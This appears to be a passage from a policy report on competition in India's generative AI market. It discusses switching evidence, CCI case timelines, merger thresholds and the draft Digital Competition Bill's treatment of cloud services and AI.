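The starting date for the price can't be exact, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. But nobody disputes that prices fell enormously, and an Indian startup that pays by the token has gained as much as an American one. Falling prices would be stronger evidence of competition if they had fallen at least as fast as costs, because even a monopolist may profit from cutting prices when technology is improving rapidly.

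The gateway figure may not reflect the wider market, because people who use a gateway have chosen a service that makes switching easy. Shares of use can also differ greatly from shares of spending. If the three American companies handled 29 of every 100 tokens at $5 per million, and cheaper rivals handled the other 71 at 50 cents per million, the three would still receive about 80% of the money. They might have lost the easy, low-priced work and kept the customers who pay most.

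The same caution applies to the startups' 63% share of application revenue, because revenue includes money that startups then pay to their suppliers. A startup that earns 100 rupees from an app and pays upstream suppliers 40 for models and computing keeps 60.

Observers with less at stake have reached a similar view of models. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), the number of model developers offering the best available combinations of quality and price rose from two to eight in three years, and they typically stay at that frontier for only a few months. The newcomers include specialised companies from the United States and China. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of their suppliers, and it supports The Dialogue's finding that developers can often replace one model with another.

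None of the findings that CCIA highlights is about market shares in chips or cloud. An earlier RBB study for the association covered the Asia-Pacific region, and its press release, CCIA's *New Economic Report Finds Dynamic Competition Across the GenAI Stack in APAC* (2026), lists only models, deployment platforms and applications as the layers studied. That study found low switching costs and cited Chinese developers who quickly moved to domestic models when OpenAI blocked their access. Because they had no choice, the episode shows that developers can switch, but not that they would do it to save 10%. The study also names India's Tata Consultancy Services as an intermediary that helps customers compare and switch models. A bank that hires such a company can probably switch more easily than an eight-person startup that has to do the work itself.

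### American subscribers and Indian developers

The most careful evidence on switching comes from American consumers. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses card payments by 174 million people between January 2021 and April 2026 to identify who paid Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The data show what people bought, rather than what they said about their choices.

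In April 2026, about 2.9% of consumers paid for at least one of the four companies' services, and 2.4% paid OpenAI. About 83% of paying customers therefore paid OpenAI, though some of them also paid a rival. By market share, OpenAI looks clearly dominant.

Customers seemed able to leave easily. Depending on the company, only 20–45% were still subscribers after a year, a lower rate than for many other subscriptions, and switching rose when a company released a major new model. Egan and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate how people would react to changes in price and quality. They found that consumers are very sensitive to price and care much more about having some AI service than about which company provides it. The researchers expect this to limit what the companies can charge, unless one offers much better quality than the others.

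This is good evidence for one part of The Dialogue's reasoning, that a company can have most of the customers and still have little power over them if they can easily leave. It is also consistent with The Dialogue's survey, in which 62% of Indian consumers found it easy to switch between services.

The finding applies only partly to Indian developers. Egan and colleagues left out business customers and free plans, and nearly all the subscriptions they studied cost $30 a month or less. A subscriber can cancel one chatbot and start another the same evening. A startup that changes the model in its Tamil helpline has to rewrite its instructions to the model, run a few hundred test calls and fix whatever breaks. If this takes an engineer ten days at 12,000 rupees a day, it costs 1.2 lakh. A cheaper model that saves 30,000 rupees a month would pay that back in four months, so developers should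 be fairly free to change models, though less free than consumers.

Low switching costs for chatbots are least informative about clouds and chips, where Indian startups have the fewest alternatives. Moving to another cloud can easily cost ten times as much, and a developer who wants to leave Nvidia may have to rewrite code and will find few other makers to buy from. The study has no data on switching in either market.

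A researcher could study Indian developers in much the same way, using invoices instead of card payments. After one cloud provider cut its prices, the invoices would show how many startups moved work to it over the next six months. If many did, the 74.5% who see enough choice would have real power over their suppliers. If hardly any did, they may have had a real choice only before they signed up with a provider.

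## What the finding means for competition law

Even if The Dialogue is right that hiring and data problems hold back more developers than large firms do, a large firm's unfair conduct may still put some developers out of business. India can deal with such cases under the Competition Act of 2002 after someone has shown harm, or it can impose duties on the largest firms in advance ("ex ante" rules), as the draft Digital Competition Bill would.

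### How a case runs under the Competition Act

The Act applies to companies of any size. Section 3 prohibits agreements that harm competition, such as price-fixing. Section 4 prohibits a dominant firm from abusing its position, though dominance itself is legal. If a cloud provider charged a competing translation startup more for the same chips, the case would go through four stages:

1. The startup complains to the CCI, or the CCI opens a case itself. Carnegie India found that the CCI opened only two digital cases of this kind on its own initiative between 2014 and 2024, and soon dismissed one of them.
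2. If the CCI sees a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to justify an inquiry, it orders its investigators to look into the matter.
3. The investigators report, the parties respond, and the CCI decides. It can order the provider to stop, make it change its terms and fine it.
4. The losing side can appeal to the National Company Law Appellate Tribunal and then to the Supreme Court.

The startup might well fail to prove dominance. Amazon Web Services, the market leader, has 32.6% of Indian cloud services. Section 4 applies to a single company or corporate group, so the CCI can't combine its share with Microsoft's and Google's to reach 65%. The Act sets no minimum share, but a third of a market with two other large suppliers is weak evidence of dominance. The CCI could examine an exclusive contract under Section 3 without proving dominance, but a discriminatory price would be much harder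 to challenge.

A 2023 amendment gave companies ways to end a case early. Before the investigators report, a company can offer commitments to change its conduct, and afterwards it can offer a settlement. In August 2026 the CCI raised the overall time for considering commitments to 180 days, according to Business Standard's *CCI revises commitment rules as Google, IndiGo proposals await decision* (2026).

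### How long cases take

Carnegie India examined three digital cases in which the CCI had issued final orders. All three were under appeal in July 2024. The starting years below come from the case numbers, and the durations are approximate.

| Case | Year opened | Time to the CCI's decision | Time on appeal by July 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Matrimony.com against Google | 2012 | 6 years | 6 years |
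| Umar Javeed and others against Google | 2018 | 4 years | 2 years |
| Hotel and restaurant associations against MakeMyTrip | 2019 | 3 years | 2 years |

The Matrimony.com case had lasted about 12 years without a final decision, longer than most startups could wait for a fair price on chips.

Carnegie India argues that the draft Bill wouldn't help much, because it would send appeals to the same tribunal and court. It contrasts India with the EU, where the European Commission takes 4.7 years on average to decide a case and the two levels of appeal take about 18 and 16 months. On this view, rules set in advance make more sense in Europe, where most of the delay comes before the appeals.

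But the Indian cases also spent three to six years at the CCI, about 4.3 on average, which is close to the European figure. Rules that shortened this stage could save years in India too, even if appeals stayed slow. Google and Amazon partly funded the research, and Google is the defendant in two of the three cases.

A newer case moved faster. The CCI ordered an investigation into Google's treatment of real-money gaming apps in November 2024 and closed it about 22 months later, in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *CCI closes antitrust inquiry against Google over real-money gaming apps* (2026). Three weeks before the closure, Google had a commitment proposal pending with the CCI, apparently in this case. If so, commitments may prove much quicker than a full decision and two appeals, though one case can't establish that.

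The CCI can also issue an interim order while it investigates, but the Supreme Court set a demanding test for such orders in 2010. The CCI must be more certain of a violation than it needs to be to start an investigation, and the order must be necessary. In addition, either a party must be likely to suffer irreparable damage or there must be a definite threat to competition.

Carnegie India's yearly figures add up to 71 requests for interim relief between 2014 and 2024, of which the CCI granted about six. In most of the 71 cases the CCI saw no violation to investigate, so the low total doesn't necessarily show extreme reluctance. The CCI saw a prima facie case in at least 11, so it may have granted relief in as many as half of the cases where relief was possible.

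### Buying a rival

A large firm can also remove a competitor by buying it. Before the 2023 amendment, firms didn't have to notify the CCI of an acquisition if the target's assets or turnover were small enough. A cloud company could have paid 2,500 crore rupees for a startup with an excellent Tamil speech model and annual revenue of 50 lakh without a CCI review.

The amendment added a deal-value threshold, which requires companies to get the CCI's approval for any deal worth more than 2,000 crore rupees (about $220 million at 90 rupees to the dollar) if the target has substantial business operations in India, according to the Standing Committee on Finance's *Evolving Role of Competition Commission of India in the Economy* (2025). The CCI can then block a harmful purchase before it happens, which is usually easier than splitting up a merged company.

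Many purchases of Indian AI startups would fall below the 2,000 crore deal-value threshold. A firm could spend 3,000 crore on ten startups, at 300 crore each, without any one deal reaching it. The lawyer Ghosh (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Competition Act, 2002* that the CCI, in its AI market study, recommended closer monitoring of AI deals, including minority stakes and partnerships. Monitoring could reveal a pattern of small purchases, but the deal-value rule wouldn't let the CCI stop them.

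### What the draft Bill would do

The Bill would replace proof of dominance with a test of size. Under the 2024 draft, a company had to meet at least one financial threshold and one user threshold in each of the previous three years, according to the GW Competition & Innovation Lab's *Overview of India's Digital Competition Bill, 2024*. The government has since been testing higher thresholds. Most of the ranges in this table come from CCIA's *India’s Digital Competition Bill* (2026).

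| Threshold | 2024 draft | Under study in 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Turnover in India | 4,000 crore rupees | 5,000–50,000 crore rupees |
| Value of goods sold through the platform in India | 16,000 crore rupees | 16,000–100,000 crore rupees |
| Global turnover | $30 billion | Kept |
| Global market value | $75 billion | Kept |
| End users in India | 10 million | 10–500 million |
| Business users in India | 10,000 | Sources differ |

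The CCI would designate each qualifying company as a "systemically significant digital enterprise" and could designate a smaller company using 16 qualitative criteria. A company that crossed the thresholds could not avoid designation by showing that it lacked market power, whereas the European Union's Digital Markets Act allows that argument in exceptional cases.

Designated companies would then have to follow rules on matters such as:

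- favouring their own products over rivals' products
- tying or bundling services together
- using business customers' non-public data to compete with them
- letting users move their data elsewhere

The CCI would write detailed rules for each kind of service and check companies' regular compliance reports. Business Standard's *Digital regulation* puts the maximum penalty at 10%, and the corporate affairs ministry told the finance committee that the Bill's penalties are in line with the existing Act's.

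In the translation example, the startup would only have to show that its cloud provider was a designated company and had broken a rule, not that it was dominant. Designation can be quick. The European law came into force in November 2022, and the first companies the Commission designated submitted their compliance reports about 16 months later, in March 2024. India would probably need longer, because the European law itself sets out the duties, while the CCI would have to write many of its own.

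### Where the Bill stands

India has no law of this kind yet. After the 2024 consultation drew 106 comments, the government paused the Bill. In an official reply of August 2025, the government said it needed further market studies before proceeding (reproduced in TaxGuru, 2025). The corporate affairs ministry launched one in November 2025 (Patel, 2025, *Betting on Digital Competition Bill, Indian ministry launches study to test scope*). The Management Development Institute, which also gathered the data for the CCI's AI study, is running it.

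Accounts from the summer of 2026 differ on whether the Bill is still moving forward. In July, *CCI may consider market study on digital economy* (Surabhi, 2026) described it as "on the backburner". In August, CCIA expected the ministry's study to end around October and thought a new draft could appear in December 2026 or February 2027. CCIA opposes the Bill and wants the US government to intervene, so it has a reason to make the matter look urgent. But the study's questionnaire includes a request for specific thresholds, which suggests that officials are still working on a law.

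### Cloud is covered, but AI mostly isn't

The 2024 draft Bill lists nine services, including cloud services, search engines and operating systems. It doesn't list AI models or chips. It also leaves out virtual assistants, which the European law covers. Nvidia's chip business, the most concentrated part of the AI value chain, would therefore be outside the Bill.

The Bill could still cover some AI products, because its definitions are broad and the draft allows other services to be added. Coniglio (2026), of the American think tank ITIF, argues in his reply to the ministry's questionnaire, *Comments to Management Development Institute*, that search is competitive and needs no new rules. As evidence, he quotes OpenAI's finance chief as saying that the company's share of search rose from about 6% to 12% in six months. A regulator could use the same figure to argue that ChatGPT is a search engine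 and belongs on the list.

The three largest cloud companies would easily pass the global financial tests, so higher thresholds for turnover in India would mainly exempt Indian platforms. The threshold for business users matters more. CCIA gives the range under study as 10 million to 500 million, which would exempt almost any cloud company that counted only its business customers. That range is probably a copying error, because it is identical to the one for end users. Coniglio's reply shows an option of 10,000 to 100,000, which the largest cloud companies could plausibly meet.

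The ministry also asked whether cloud services should stay on the list and whether to add emerging services. Coniglio answered no to both, citing competition among Microsoft, Amazon, Google and cheaper Indian providers. ACT (2026), an association of app developers, complains that the Bill defines cloud services so broadly that it includes ordinary Indian businesses, and that only the financial thresholds exempt them.

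### The CCI's own plan for AI

The CCI's October 2025 study mainly recommended that companies audit their own algorithms, and it did not call for new AI regulation at this stage, according to Mondaq. In a self-audit, a company would document how its algorithm works, what data it uses and how the company tested it for risks such as collusion. Companies would also explain in plain language how algorithms affect their prices and recommendations.

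These audits are better suited to a shop's pricing software than to a cloud company's treatment of startups. A cloud company could fully document its pricing algorithm without revealing that it charges competitors more. A more useful audit would record the prices, waiting times and contract terms for customers who compete with the provider and for similar customers who don't. But a company that discriminated would be unlikely to volunteer such a record. Mondaq warns that without binding disclosure or independent audits, self-regulation may do little more than signal good intentions.

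The study also recommended better access to computing and data for smaller firms, open technical standards, and rules that make data easier to move between services. The IndiaAI Mission provides computing and datasets, but it began before the study, so the Mission's results don't show that the CCI's plan is working.

The reported follow-up is mostly more research. In July 2026, Surabhi reported that the CCI was planning another study, this time of digital companies in general. The CCI's Digital Markets Division, which coordinated the AI study, had provision for a core team of only seven people in 2025, according to the Standing Committee on Finance. The CCI had asked for 55 more posts across the organisation. A team of seven would struggle to inspect many companies' self-audits, and would find it even harder to enforce the Bill.

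### Regulating too early or too late

India's taxi apps show why early action can be a mistake. In 2015 the CCI saw a prima facie case of predatory pricing against Ola but refused to order Ola to stop during the investigation. One member would have granted the order. In 2021 the CCI dismissed a similar case against Uber and noted that the taxi industry had grown by as much as 1,900% since such apps appeared, according to Carnegie India. ACT points out that a Bengaluru startup has since challenged the established companies with a different business model. An order in 2015 might have slowed the industry's growth without protecting anyone.

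A taxi driver can easily keep two apps on one phone, but an AI startup may have to spend 12 lakh rupees to change cloud providers. The Standing Committee on Finance warns that a few companies can take control of digital markets before a regulator finishes its case. Experts cited by Storyboard18 say the delay in passing the Bill also lets dominant companies continue harmful practices.

The longer competition cases take, the stronger the argument for the Bill. Suppose unnecessary rules would cost the economy 200 crore rupees, and exclusion would cost it 100 crore a year until the CCI stopped it. Suppose also that the rules would prevent all the harm from exclusion. If a case takes two years, exclusion costs 200 crore, so the rules are worthwhile only if the chance of exclusion is above 50%. If it takes 12 years, exclusion costs 1,200 crore, and the rules are worthwhile if the chance is above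 about 14%.

The harm the rules might do is just as uncertain. ACT commissioned surveys of more than 1,000 small technology companies in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Six in ten of the European and British companies reported delayed access to the newest AI models, and ACT warns that India could face the same problem. But European companies are subject to several new digital laws at once, so rules like those in the Bill can't have caused all the delays. Indian startups would suffer if a cloud company responded to new duties by launching its services later in India.

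The Week (2026) published a different objection, that fixed thresholds discourage investors from funding challengers because they limit growth. That worry seems remote for most AI startups. A startup with annual revenue of 50 lakh rupees would have to grow 8,000-fold to reach even the 2024 draft's threshold for turnover in India.

The Dialogue's findings bear on the two mistakes in different ways:

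| Finding | Which mistake it warns against | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 74.5% of developers see enough choice of compute providers | Regulating too early | A provider that treats new customers badly may lose them |
| Over 79% of developers see open-source models as at least a partial substitute | Regulating too early | Owners of proprietary models have less power over prices |
| 74% of consumers report a better experience from integrated services | Regulating too early | A ban on bundling could remove something they like |
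| 25.5% of developers don't report enough choice of compute providers | Waiting too long | Some may already depend on one supplier |
| 38% of consumers don't report that switching is easy | Waiting too long | Rivals may find it hard to win them over |

The finding on integrated services supports Carnegie Endowment's point that the nine practices in the draft Bill aren't always harmful. A cloud company that includes a database with its computing may save a startup weeks of work. The CCI told the finance committee that rules set in advance should cover only the very largest companies and only conduct that is "unambiguously anti-competitive".

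On the whole, the survey makes broad rules for AI models look premature. It is less reassuring about cloud services, where switching is expensive, and not at all reassuring about chips, which the Bill wouldn't cover anyway.

### Shortages and exclusion can occur together

The survey's main findings, on talent and data, don't help much with this choice. If a cloud provider overcharges a startup for competing with it, that is no fairer because the startup is also short of engineers. The CCI doesn't have to prove that a company's conduct was the startup's biggest problem. In June 2026 Snehil Khanor, founder of the dating app Truly Madly, made a similar point when he said digital markets "cannot thrive on talent alone when critical gateways are controlled by a few", according to India Gazette's *New Data Shows Big Tech Lock-In Is Limiting Consumer Choice*. He was commenting on a consumer survey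 that a group of Indian companies had commissioned, and such companies could gain from rules on their larger rivals.

A talent shortage can even make exclusion easier. Moving to another cloud might take an engineer 50 days, and a startup that can't spare or hire one has to stay even if its provider raises the price. The shortage that tops The Dialogue's list may therefore give the provider more power over its customers.

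A shortage of engineers isn't evidence of misconduct, since large companies may simply be outbidding startups for them. But Section 3 of the Competition Act could prohibit a secret agreement among several large companies not to hire from one another.

The same distinction applies to data. A ministry that publishes its rice figures as PDFs makes them hard for every developer to use, and competition law can't fix that. If a dominant payments company sold transaction records to most buyers but refused startups building rival fraud detectors, the CCI would have good reason to investigate. A startup in either situation might tell a survey that data was its biggest problem.

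The CCI could look for exclusion directly by asking the three largest cloud companies what they charged 50 startups that compete with them and 50 similar customers that don't. A consistent price gap that differences in cost don't explain would justify opening a case. If the CCI then couldn't act because none of the three was dominant, Parliament would have a specific reason to include cloud services in the Bill.
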